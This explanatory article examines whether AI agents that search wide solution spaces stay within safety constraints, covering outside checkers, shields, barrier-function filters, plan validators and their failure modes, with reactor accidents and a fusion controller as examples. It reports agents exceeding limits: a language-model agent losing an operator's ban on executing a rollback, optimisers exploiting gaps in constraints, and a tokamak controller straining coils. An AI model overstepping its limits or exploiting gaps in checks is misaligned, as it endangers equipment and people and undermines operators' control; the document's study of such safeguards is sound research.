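# Can AI agents that search more widely than human experts be trusted to stay within safety constraints?

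## What it means to search a larger solution space under safety constraints

Engineers have long used computers to find the best design within set limits, such as the lightest beam that will still bear a load. In recent years they have begun to give this search to AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation, choose actions towards a goal and often carry them out. Such agents have controlled the magnets of a tokamak, an experimental fusion device, and run the cooling of data centres. They appeal to engineers partly because they can consider plans no human specialist would try. Some of those plans are better than the specialist's, but others break unwritten limits that specialists respect, and engineers may not be able to tell which kind they have from the plan alone.

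### The terms, applied to a tank

Suppose a plant heats a tank of liquid to 110 °C by passing steam through a jacket around it. A plan is a sequence of valve settings. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on task planning for robots, defines a plan more generally as a finite sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to one that satisfies the goal. The *solution space* is the set of all plans the agent can consider. The *objective* is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, here the heating time. A plan is *feasible* if the plant can execute it and the liquid reaches 110 °C, whether or not the plan is safe.

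Constraints restrict which plans an agent may choose. The US workplace-safety rule in the eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, along with the consequences of going outside them. Limits recorded this way are *written constraints*. A *hard constraint* is a limit that no accepted plan may break, however large the gain. A *soft constraint* either penalizes violations or allows a limited amount of them. If the penalty is small enough, a plan can score higher by breaking the limit. For example, if each minute saved earns one point and each degree above the limit loses four, a plan that saves 30 minutes by overshooting by 5 degrees gains ten points overall. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard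 constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with a car collision, and soft constraints for preferences, exploration in simulation and violations from which the system can recover.

Plants also run their processes some distance from the safe limit. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes a process with a normal operating zone of 100–120 °C and a response zone outside it, where operators or automatic controls bring the temperature back before it reaches the safe limit. The *safety margin* is the gap between the limit a check uses and the real limit.

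A *planner* works out a sequence of actions in advance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action based on the system's current state. A *checker* is a separate component that accepts, alters or rejects what the agent proposes. In the robot system in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), the checker is an inspector that must approve each plan before the robot moves. A rejected plan goes back to the planner with a rebuilt list of the constraints that apply, and after three failed inspections the system calls for human help. A *safety filter* is a checker that works during operation and changes an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. The *fallback* is the simpler controller, safe state or person that takes over when the agent stops.

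Much of the evidence concerns agents that learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, set out the standard form. At each time *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and it receives a reward *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) while the environment moves to a new state. Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected return,

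J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the tank, the state might be the temperature, the action a valve setting and the reward minus one for every minute that passes. Nothing in the formula limits how the agent earns its reward. Safety has to enter through the reward itself, through a constraint on the policy, or through a checker.

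A *language-model agent* is built differently. Developers start with a large language model, a system trained to predict text, and add planning, memory and tools so that its output can run code, change a database or move a robot. People often state the agent's goal and limits in ordinary sentences, which are easy to write but also easy to leave incomplete.

### What a wider search adds

The problem in its general form is short:

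choose x in X to maximise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

Here X is the solution space, f scores a plan, and g measures how far the plan goes over the limit, so a negative value means the plan stays below the limit. For the tank, f is minus the heating time. If the written limit is a thermometer reading of 130 °C, then g is the peak reading minus 130. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the same problem with a cost to minimise and any number of constraints. They use "feasible" more strictly, for points that satisfy all the constraints. For systems that change over time, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add a model that predicts the next state from the present state, the action and random disturbance. They allow the model, the objective and the constraints each to be partly unknown, as they usually are in practice.

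V(X) is the best score of any plan in X that satisfies g(x) ≤ 0. If a larger space X′ contains all of X, then V(X′) ≥ V(X), because every acceptable plan in X is also in X′. Enlarging the space therefore can't lower the best achievable score, though a real search may miss the best plan.

Let h(x) ≤ 0 be the real safety limit, which the written limit g(x) ≤ 0 only approximates. The dangerous plans are those with g(x) ≤ 0 < h(x), which satisfy the written limit but violate the real one. Enlarging X can never shrink this set either. The agent chooses the highest-scoring plan that satisfies the written limit, and since limits usually reduce performance, dangerous plans will often score well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a related effect in systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the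 model predicts too optimistically.

In a hypothetical example, the liquid starts to decompose above 130 °C, and the thermometer sits in the middle of the tank, away from the hot wall.

| Plan | Heating time | Peak thermometer reading | Hottest liquid, at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle steam throughout | 60 min | 112 °C | 115 °C |
| Strong steam, then tapering | 45 min | 118 °C | 124 °C |
| Full steam throughout | 30 min | 126 °C | 150 °C |

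Operators who only use gentle steam need an hour. An agent that can consider all three plans will pick full steam, because that plan's reading of 126 °C satisfies the written limit. If g had referred to the hottest liquid, the same agent would have picked the tapering plan, which is safe and 15 minutes faster than anything the operators do. So wider search can help or harm, depending on how accurate g is in the regions the search reaches, and often nobody has checked g there.

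### Three kinds of failure

An agent can break a constraint it was given in writing, whether or not it still has access to that constraint. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) studies a case in which an operator asks a language-model agent to prepare a rollback (a return to an earlier software version) after a failed deployment. The operator forbids the agent to execute the rollback and tells it to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. A tool for executing the rollback becomes available only after the check fails. Runs of the same model on this task took identical first steps and diverged at the third, after the constraint had dropped out of the information that one of them was working from.

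An agent can also meet every written constraint and break an unwritten one. Experienced operators of the tank may know that full steam scorches the liquid at the wall, but nobody may ever have put this in the instructions. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to the step that translates human restrictions into a form a planner can use. If the translation misses an implicit requirement, a planner can satisfy the narrow specification and still violate its intent. *SPOC* (2026) tests household-style planning both with the safety constraints in the instructions and with only the task description, where the agent has to infer the constraints.

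In the remaining kind of failure, the limits are right but the model used for checking makes a wrong prediction, so it passes a plan that is unsafe in the world. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If its internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution may then leave too little time to stop. In the tank example, the written limit may cover all the liquid, but if the checker's model assumes perfect mixing, it will predict a wall temperature close to the thermometer reading and pass the full-steam plan.

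The same scorched batch can therefore come from an unstated limit or from a model that got the temperature wrong, and these causes need different remedies. Stronger enforcement helps when a written constraint is broken, but not when the constraint is missing. Writing down more limits doesn't fix a faulty model, which needs better data or a wider safety margin.

### Why experts search a smaller space

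Human specialists rarely choose from everything they could physically do, partly because rules deliberately narrow their options. The federal rule in the eCFR, for example, requires employers to train operators in written procedures and to repeat the training at least every three years. A team that includes someone with experience of the specific process must analyse its hazards. Employers can change the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, but they must first consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety.

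Habit and tacit knowledge narrow the search further. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot-planning system, recovers implicit norms, such as stopping at red lights or keeping a polite distance from people, from logs of earlier robot operation. Every log shows acceptable behaviour, but no label marks which feature made it acceptable. An expert's routine similarly satisfies constraints that the expert may be unable to list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that people find it hard to communicate constraints that are conditional or seldom come into play, so an interview is most likely to miss those.

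Staying close to familiar plans therefore protects against hazards that nobody has identified, because a plan that resembles many safe ones probably shares whatever unstated properties kept them safe. A wide search gives up this protection.

The protection has limits, as two reactor explosions in the United States show. *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion* (EHS Today) reports that operators at T2 Laboratories in Florida were making their 175th batch of a chemical in 2007 when the cooling system failed. Above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly hotter than normal production, the recipe set off a second, unwanted reaction that the company had not recognised. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of trouble, killing four people and injuring 32. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board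 (CSB), lists the recognition of reactive hazards first among the key issues. The company's many similar batches had provided little evidence of what would happen at temperatures just outside the usual range.

The other case shows that familiar operating conditions can be hazardous. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. For the CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025), investigators tested representative samples of the reactor's contents, which contained sugar, phosphoric acid, sodium hydroxide, water and an antifoam additive. *CSB publishes 2nd update for November* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) reports that the mixture began a heat-releasing decomposition at about 226 °F (108 °C), and that a runaway reaction was possible even within the reactor's normal operating range. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion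 at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) lists safe operating limits as one of its safety issues.

### What "trusted" can mean

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. This description does not establish what would justify confidence that an agent does so, and people who argue about trust often have different justifications in mind.

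Trust can rest on a proof under assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that certifies that a system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. The guarantee may be absolute or may bound the probability of a violation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also counts both as guaranteed safety by design. Proofs are attractive for a wide search because they can cover plans that nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. But a proof ensures safety only if the model is accurate and the specification captures what safety requires. For example, a valid proof that the thermometer never reads above 130 °C would not make the wall of the tank any cooler.

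Trust can also rest on a measured violation rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, which might lead one to conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, because by the usual statistical rule, a million miles without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An agent that keeps searching can change the conditions itself, by moving to plans that the test didn't cover.

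A rate also needs a stated period. Brunke and colleagues define a probabilistic constraint as one that holds with at least a given probability at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a stricter requirement, that the system stay in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of having no violations.

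Finally, people may trust a system because it stays safe even when the agent errs. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which an AI model acts, and treats the model as able to propose any action. People then don't need to trust the model, its training or its prompts, but they still need to trust the boundary policy, the verification software and the assumption that every external effect passes through the boundary. A relay that cuts off the steam at a set temperature protects the tank in a similar way. It will work however odd the agent's plan is, provided the engineers designed it for the right hazard. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that the pressure rose beyond the capacity of the emergency relief system, and that the explosion killed two workers.

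### Four views

Some researchers and engineers would let agents search without restriction and have a checker outside the agent examine every plan before the agent acts on it. Others distrust wide search itself, because a strong optimiser tends to find whatever the constraints leave out. A more optimistic group expects that training can teach agents to stay within the limits, including some unstated ones. The most cautious would keep the search close to established practice and have people decide on each plan.

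## The view that every plan should be checked outside the agent

Nobody can predict what an unrestricted search will turn up, but engineers who favour an outside checker argue that safety doesn't require such predictions. If a separate component examines every plan before the agent acts on it, and never accepts an unsafe one, it makes no difference whether a careful engineer or a random number generator proposed the plan, so the agent can search as widely as its designers like. People then have to trust the checker instead of the agent, and the checker is usually much smaller and has only one job.

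The position has supporters in several fields. In AI planning, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should supply ideas for plans and external verifiers should decide which ones to accept. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a protective component to a learning agent, with guarantees that depend very little on how the agent learns. In control engineering, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys a method that changes an existing controller's commands only as much as safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) introduces filters of this kind for complex control systems. Its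 lead author, Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studies how to certify learning controllers for aircraft and spacecraft.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Map colouring shows how much easier it can be to check a solution than to find one. Suppose someone must colour a map of 100 countries, each in one piece, with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to colour the map, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and no known method quickly finds a valid one for every map. Checking a finished map only requires comparing the colours of fewer than 300 pairs of neighbours.

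Checking a plan often takes much less work than finding one. An agent that can take any of 20 actions at each of 30 steps has about 10³⁹ possible plans, but the checker only has to follow one of them through 30 steps. If engineers widen the choice to 200 actions, the number of plans grows by a factor of 10³⁰, while the work of checking one plan stays roughly the same. This is the main attraction of outside checking for people who want to use a very wide search.

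Easy checking makes the arrangement practical, but its safety depends on the checker being *sound*, which means that every plan it accepts satisfies the constraints it checks. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a checker can be unsound even when the problem is easy to check. In graph-colouring tests (the map problem in abstract form), they found GPT-4 no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. When the model criticised its own answers and tried again, it did worse than when it gave only its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

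GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models check plans. The case for a separate checker doesn't depend on these scores, because a model that misunderstands the task slightly when it plans will probably misunderstand it in the same way when it checks.

The comparison is also most fair for a fixed plan in a well-understood setting. A policy responds to whatever happens, so checking it in advance means considering every state the system might reach, which can be as hard as finding a good policy. Most of the methods below avoid this difficulty by checking single actions during operation, but they require a lot of preparation.

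### Removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses

The simplest outside check happens before the agent chooses an action. At each step, a separate component removes any available actions that break a rule, and the agent picks from the rest. Programmers call this *action masking*. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent would open a steam valve fully with probability 0.6, halfway with 0.3 and not at all with 0.1. If a rule forbids opening it fully, the mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The agent then can't take the forbidden action, even while it is still learning by trial and error.

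Developers can do something similar with language-model agents, because they decide which tools an agent may call. In the deployment case from *The Missing Boundary*, a mask could have withheld the rollback tool until the release owner agreed, whether or not the model still had the operator's instruction. Qi and colleagues list such permission gates among the controls that apply when an agent acts, along with sandboxes that limit what a tool can affect.

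A mask that considers only the current action can allow an action that breaks no limit now but leads to a state from which nobody can avoid a catastrophic failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Driving on breaks no rule until the car goes over the edge, but the car has to brake well before that to stop in time.

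### Shields that look ahead

A *shield* is a checker that engineers compute in advance to forbid any action that might make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues build theirs from rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Typical rules are "the level is always below 100" and "whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for at least three seconds".

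The engineers also write a rough model of the agent's environment, which can leave out most of the detail but must allow for everything that could really happen. Software then combines the rules and the model into a game between two players. The system picks the actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The software works out all the states from which the system can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. During operation, the shield permits only actions that are certain to leave the system in one of those states.

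Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, while users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent's task is to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

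The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that nobody wrote down but that follows from solving the combined game, which has 602 states. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and possibly none flow out. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the rules count as a violation. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain after the valve closes and before it can open again. Between these levels the agent can do anything the three-second rule allows, including things a human expert would not think of.

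The same construction ensures that the system always has at least one permitted action. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

Engineers can place a shield before the agent, where it masks unsafe actions, or after it, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. In the second case, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this second kind of shield has to stay in place once training ends. If training credits an unsafe action with the reward its safe replacement earned, the agent may well keep proposing unsafe actions, because it is never penalized for them.

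This arrangement lets engineers treat the agent as a black box. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts it with methods that build the rules into the policy, where engineers must derive a new policy whenever the rules or the surroundings change. Other shields start from a formal proof. The engineer models a controller that leaves some choices open, then proves that every choice the model allows is safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on ModelPlex, a tool that turns such a model into a program that tests each action during operation.

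### Limiting how fast a system may approach its limit

Shields of this type work with a finite number of states and actions. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or speed, control engineers more often use *control barrier functions*. These build on work from the 1940s by Nagumo, who found the conditions under which a system that starts inside a given region never leaves it. They add a rule that applies throughout the region and grows stricter towards its edge.

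In this method h stands for the room left before the limit, so that positive values are safe. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, give the condition for a system that acts in steps. In words, it is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning. The condition lets the system use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining room in any one step.

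If a tank has a limit of 100 °C and is now at 90 °C, it has 10 degrees of room left. With γ = 0.2, at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 degrees must remain after the next step, so the temperature may rise to at most 92 °C. If the agent proposes a rise of 5 degrees, the filter substitutes the closest permitted rise, which is 2 degrees. Formally, it minimises (u − 5)² over all rises u of at most 2. If the agent proposes a rise of 1.5 degrees, the filter passes it unchanged.

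At 92 °C there are 8 degrees left, and the next step may use 1.6 of them. The allowance keeps shrinking as the remaining room does. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that this keeps the system within the limit. Applying the condition k times leaves at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the original room, which never falls below zero. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that smaller values of γ keep the system further from the boundary.

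| γ | Largest first rise from 90 °C | Highest possible temperature after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 degrees | 92.3 °C |
| 0.2 | 2 degrees | 96.7 °C |
| 1 | 10 degrees | 100 °C |

The condition also applies after the limit has been exceeded. If noise or an error in the model takes the tank to 105 °C, then h is −5 and the next value must be at least −4, so the temperature has to fall to 104 °C or below. Ames and colleagues consider this return towards safety an important practical advantage. It is more useful when the harm can still be avoided, as when a robot has drifted slightly out of its lane, than when the liquid has already decomposed.

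The guarantee holds only if some action is permitted at every step, and in this example there may not always be one. Suppose the metal jacket around the tank holds enough heat to warm the liquid by another 3 degrees after the steam is off. At 90 °C the condition allows a rise of 2 degrees, but if those 3 degrees all arrive in the next step, the liquid exceeds that limit even with the valve closed. A better function than the room below 100 °C is h, defined as 100 minus the temperature the liquid would reach with the steam off. Its value now is 7, and closing the valve keeps it at 7. A permitted action therefore exists at every step, because h already accounts for the warming that can no longer be prevented.

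Finding such a function is the difficult part. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers who have a barrier function can build the filter fairly easily, but that no universal formula exists for the function itself. A common alternative is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest region from which a system can stay safe. The tutorial applies it to a simulated car on a race track, described by two coordinates, a heading, a speed and a rate of turn. As the car goes faster, the safe region shrinks away from the track's edges because the car needs more space to stop or turn. Standard software computes this region on a grid. With 100 values for each of the five quantities, the grid has 10 billion points, and a sixth quantity would raise that to a trillion.

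For systems with many more quantities, the tutorial recommends training a neural network to approximate the function. It also warns that calling the function a "certificate" does not imply that anyone can verify it efficiently. This qualifies the argument that checking is easier than finding. Checking one action against a good barrier function takes a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to find the function and show that it is valid. If the function comes from training, people are being asked to trust a learned component.

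### Can a filter do more than say no?

Critics object that a filter can veto an action without supplying a better plan. The safe action closest to a bad plan is often a slower version of the same plan. For example, if a robot drives straight at a wall with a doorway a few metres to the left, a filter that changes each command as little as possible will slow the robot until it stops in front of the wall. The robot avoids a collision but doesn't reach the next room.

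Small corrections can also add up to a large one. Autenrieb and colleagues address this with a filter that uses a learned estimate of how much correction will be needed later. If a command is safe now but leads towards repeated corrections, the filter may change it early. They tested this in a simulation of a small quadrotor aircraft flying around two spherical obstacles. From 100 starting conditions not used in training, the new filter needed on average about half as much total correction as the ordinary one. The learned estimate only affects the choice among actions that already satisfy the barrier condition, so an error in the estimate makes the flight less efficient but no less safe. However, the filter is still designed to stay close to the original controller's commands and doesn't search independently for a better route.

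Other remedies give the agent more to do. It can give the shield a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can fall back on one the agent rated highly. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes planners that predict what the filter will do and choose their actions accordingly. A robot with such a planner would head for the doorway from the start, because it predicts that the filter would stop it at the wall. The filter stays simple, and the planner doesn't have to be trusted any further, since a bad prediction only wastes time.

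### Harm that builds up step by step

A second objection is that checking each step can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose a food colouring turns dark after 60 degree-minutes above 95 °C. A tank held at 98 °C stays below its limit of 100 °C, so every step satisfies the barrier condition. But the batch accumulates 3 degree-minutes each minute and is ruined after 20 minutes.

Engineers can often deal with this by making the running total part of the state. A batch that has used 50 of its 60 degree-minutes has 10 left. With γ at 0.2 and one step per minute, it may use up to 2 in the next minute, so the temperature must average no more than 97 °C. The same mathematics then keeps the total within its limit, provided the plant can cool the liquid quickly enough. Temporal-logic shields can similarly track how long a valve has been open.

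This remedy works only for harms that somebody has thought to count, and office software offers many that nobody has. An agent with permission to read customer records, compress files and send email could use all three to send the whole customer list to a stranger. A permission gate that checks each call separately would allow every one. A checker that receives the whole sequence could at least detect the combined effect.

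### Validating a whole plan

To validate a plan formally, a checker needs a description of the starting situation and of each possible action. An action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes to the situation. The checker begins with the starting situation and goes through the plan's actions in order. For each action, it checks that the preconditions hold, applies the effects, and tests the new situation against the safety rules. After the last action, it checks that the plan has reached its goal.

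Suppose operators want to empty the heated tank and open its hatch for cleaning. The agent proposes to shut off the steam, open the drain and open the hatch. The first action passes, and the preconditions for the second hold because the drain is closed and in working order. But the liquid is still hot, and under a safety rule the drain must never be open while it is. The checker rejects the plan at the second action and can report exactly which rule failed and why. If the agent inserts a cooling step before the drain opens, the plan passes. Testing the preconditions alone would have let the original plan through, because it was feasible.

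Checking the sequence as a whole can also reveal dependencies between distant steps. Gao and colleagues describe a robot planner, Text2Motion, that examines the geometry of an entire sequence. It can choose a way of grasping a tool because that grasp will later let the robot pull an object within reach, a connection that rating each skill on its own may miss.

For robots that take instructions in ordinary language, the rules have to refer to the current scene. Gao and colleagues report on RoboGuard, which first uses a language model to apply general rules, such as not harming anyone, to the robot's map. This model never receives the user's prompt. If a person is standing in an area, the model writes a temporal-logic rule against entering it. A second stage then resolves any conflict between the plan and the rules while departing as little as possible from what the user wanted, so it can repair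 a plan as well as reject it.

In tests with instructions written to provoke harmful behaviour, RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. When attackers adapted to the defence, they succeeded 2.5% to 5.2% of the time. These are good results against deliberate attack, but an agent that searches widely may produce different kinds of bad plan without any attacker provoking it. The remaining failures show that using logic doesn't by itself make a system sound. As Gao and colleagues point out, a checker can verify a formula exactly and still be wrong about the scene the formula describes.

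A valid plan can also go out of date if the drain jams or a person walks into an area that was empty when the robot made the plan. Gao and colleagues therefore hold that checking plans cannot replace checking commands as the system carries them out. They describe designs in which each short batch of actions expires after a set time and must then be checked again before the robot can execute it. A plant might validate the cleaning plan in the morning and still need a barrier function or an interlock on the drain in the afternoon.

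### Propose, check, reject, replan

When there is time to replan, the agent can use the reasons for a rejection to improve its plan. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* describes an inspector that does this with a robot. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a version called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics each check a different aspect of it. Any criticism goes into the model's next prompt, and the process repeats until the critics accept a plan.

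The critics determine whether the result is sound, while the model determines whether the loop is *complete*, meaning that it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. If the model never generates a suitable plan, the loop runs until somebody stops it, and the outcome is safe but useless. A generator that is better or searches more widely improves the results without weakening the guarantee of soundness, which is why supporters of outside checking welcome the wider search that others fear.

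A loop can also get good results from a weak generator. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) combined GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model, with an external verifier. On one set of test problems, 50 rounds cost $2.48 and brought the success rate to 97%. The model and price date from 2024, but many attempts can still make up for unreliable proposals. According to the paper, the quality of the generator still limits how well such loops perform.

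The loop addresses the complaint about vetoes better than a filter does, because each rejection comes with a reason and leads to a new attempt. But a model takes time to write a new plan, which is fine for a tank that can stay at a safe temperature for a minute but not for a racing car at the edge of its grip. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) therefore uses a filter that decides in real time whether to apply a command or modify it.

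For many tasks, also, nobody knows how to write the critic. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) concedes that sound verifiers are infeasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and adds that people can then more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic, because they have nothing to compare it with. The paper relies on human experts in such cases. Supporters of outside checking thus accept that somebody has to write a constraint down before the loop can enforce it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models could also help with this, by drafting a description of the task for people to correct before planning begins.

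### What the guarantees assume

These methods all guarantee safety only under certain conditions, which need as much attention in a real plant as the checker itself. Gao and colleagues stress that a filter needs an up-to-date estimate of the system's state as well as a correct calculation. If the thermometer lags by a minute, the filter may allow a rise of 2 degrees in a tank that has already warmed as much as is allowed. The stepwise barrier condition also does not cover a temperature that shoots up and comes down again between readings.

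*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes how many existing filters guard against errors in learned components by comparing the agent's commands with a backup policy that never uses the output of machine learning. This is sensible for a tank with a simple thermometer, but a drone that navigates by camera has no other source of information, and a change in the weather can degrade its vision system's output without any obvious sign of failure. The paper finds the usual precaution much too conservative for such machines. It proposes monitoring the perception system and triggering a fallback when that system becomes unreliable.

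The checker must also receive every action in time to block it. If an agent controls the steam valve through a checked channel but the cooling pump through an unchecked one, it can overheat the tank by turning off the pump. The agent and the checker may also depend on the same hardware or data. Gao and colleagues note that a single fault in shared memory, processor time, power or state estimates can disable both a policy and its safeguard. A checker that runs on the agent's computer is not fully independent, because overloading that computer can also delay the checks.

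Even with a sound method, the calculation may find no permitted action when the system is already close to its limit. *Predictive safety filters* reduce this risk by accepting a command only if they can find a complete backup course that starts from the resulting state, stays within all the limits and ends somewhere the system can remain safely. If they can't find one, they substitute the closest command that does have a backup. As long as the model is exact, the system can always follow the last backup found.

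Models of real equipment are never exact, so engineers add a safety margin. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that robust barrier functions adjust the condition so that the system stays safe despite any model error up to a stated size. In the tank at 90 °C, if the real temperature may rise by up to half a degree more than the model predicts, the filter should allow a predicted rise of 1.5 degrees instead of 2. Close to the limit, where the allowed rise is less than half a degree, the filter has to turn on active cooling. This protects the tank only if the error never exceeds half a degree.

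Models of people are much less exact than models of tanks. *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical assistant giving advice about heating food, and a filter that changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To do this reliably, the filter would have to predict how a person will act on the advice. The formal guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for far more general AI systems would require a verified model that includes human behavior.

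A shield can stop protecting without warning when its model is wrong. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build their shield, any event the model rules out counts as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model. If 3 litres per second ever flow into the water tank, which the model rules out, the calculation treats every later action as acceptable. Engineers therefore need a separate alarm for events outside the model, especially if the agent can try plans that put the equipment in conditions where nobody has measured its behaviour.

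## The view that wide search finds what the constraints leave out

Supporters of outside checking say the source of a plan doesn't matter as long as a sound checker examines it. Critics of wide search point out that real checkers make mistakes, so the source matters a great deal. An optimiser is more likely than a random generator to propose plans that a checker wrongly accepts, because it keeps the best-scoring plans, and dangerous ones often score well. The harder and wider a system searches, the more likely it is to settle on a plan that looks good only because the model or the constraints are wrong.

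*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Some were discoveries and others were exploits, and the paper attributes both to the same optimisation. It suggests that the more capable an optimiser becomes, the less its developers can rely on typical constraints. The case closest to safety-critical engineering comes from nuclear fusion.

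### The tokamak controller

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Without constant correction, the plasma would touch the wall, lose its energy and damage the vessel. To prevent this, the control system of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne adjusts the voltages of its 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

Engineers traditionally narrow the problem of controlling a plasma before they solve it. According to a workshop presentation by Duval, Fasoli and colleagues (2023), they first choose which combinations of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's current or its vertical position. They then calculate coil currents in advance and design feedback controllers to correct the remaining errors.

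In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this arrangement with a single neural network that reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and controls all 19 coils. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, usually for one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel, and then ran on the real machine without further tuning. The reward described the plasma the operators wanted but not how to use the coils to produce it. The paper recommends specifying as little as possible, to give the algorithm the most freedom.

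The team did write down operational limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, and a training run ended with a large penalty if the controller broke one. They used the same method to keep the controller away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. They also knew that the power supplies could stick at zero when a current changed direction, so they discouraged currents near zero, and the controller learned to avoid the problem.

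In a basic test, the controller's typical error was about 0.5% in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape, where the team had considered 3% and 2 cm reasonable aims. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. When the reward covered only position and current, the system formed a less elongated plasma that doesn't have the usual vertical instability, although nobody had told it to.

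The same freedom also led to a dangerous solution. Martin Riedmiller, a team lead on the project, described it in a 2023 interview on the TalkRL Podcast. The first controller that worked on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the Lausanne physicists had not thought possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. An engineer in Lausanne would have known not to do this, but the designers of the learning system did not, so neither the reward nor the limits covered it. The physicists found the new strategy interesting, but they asked the team never to use it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

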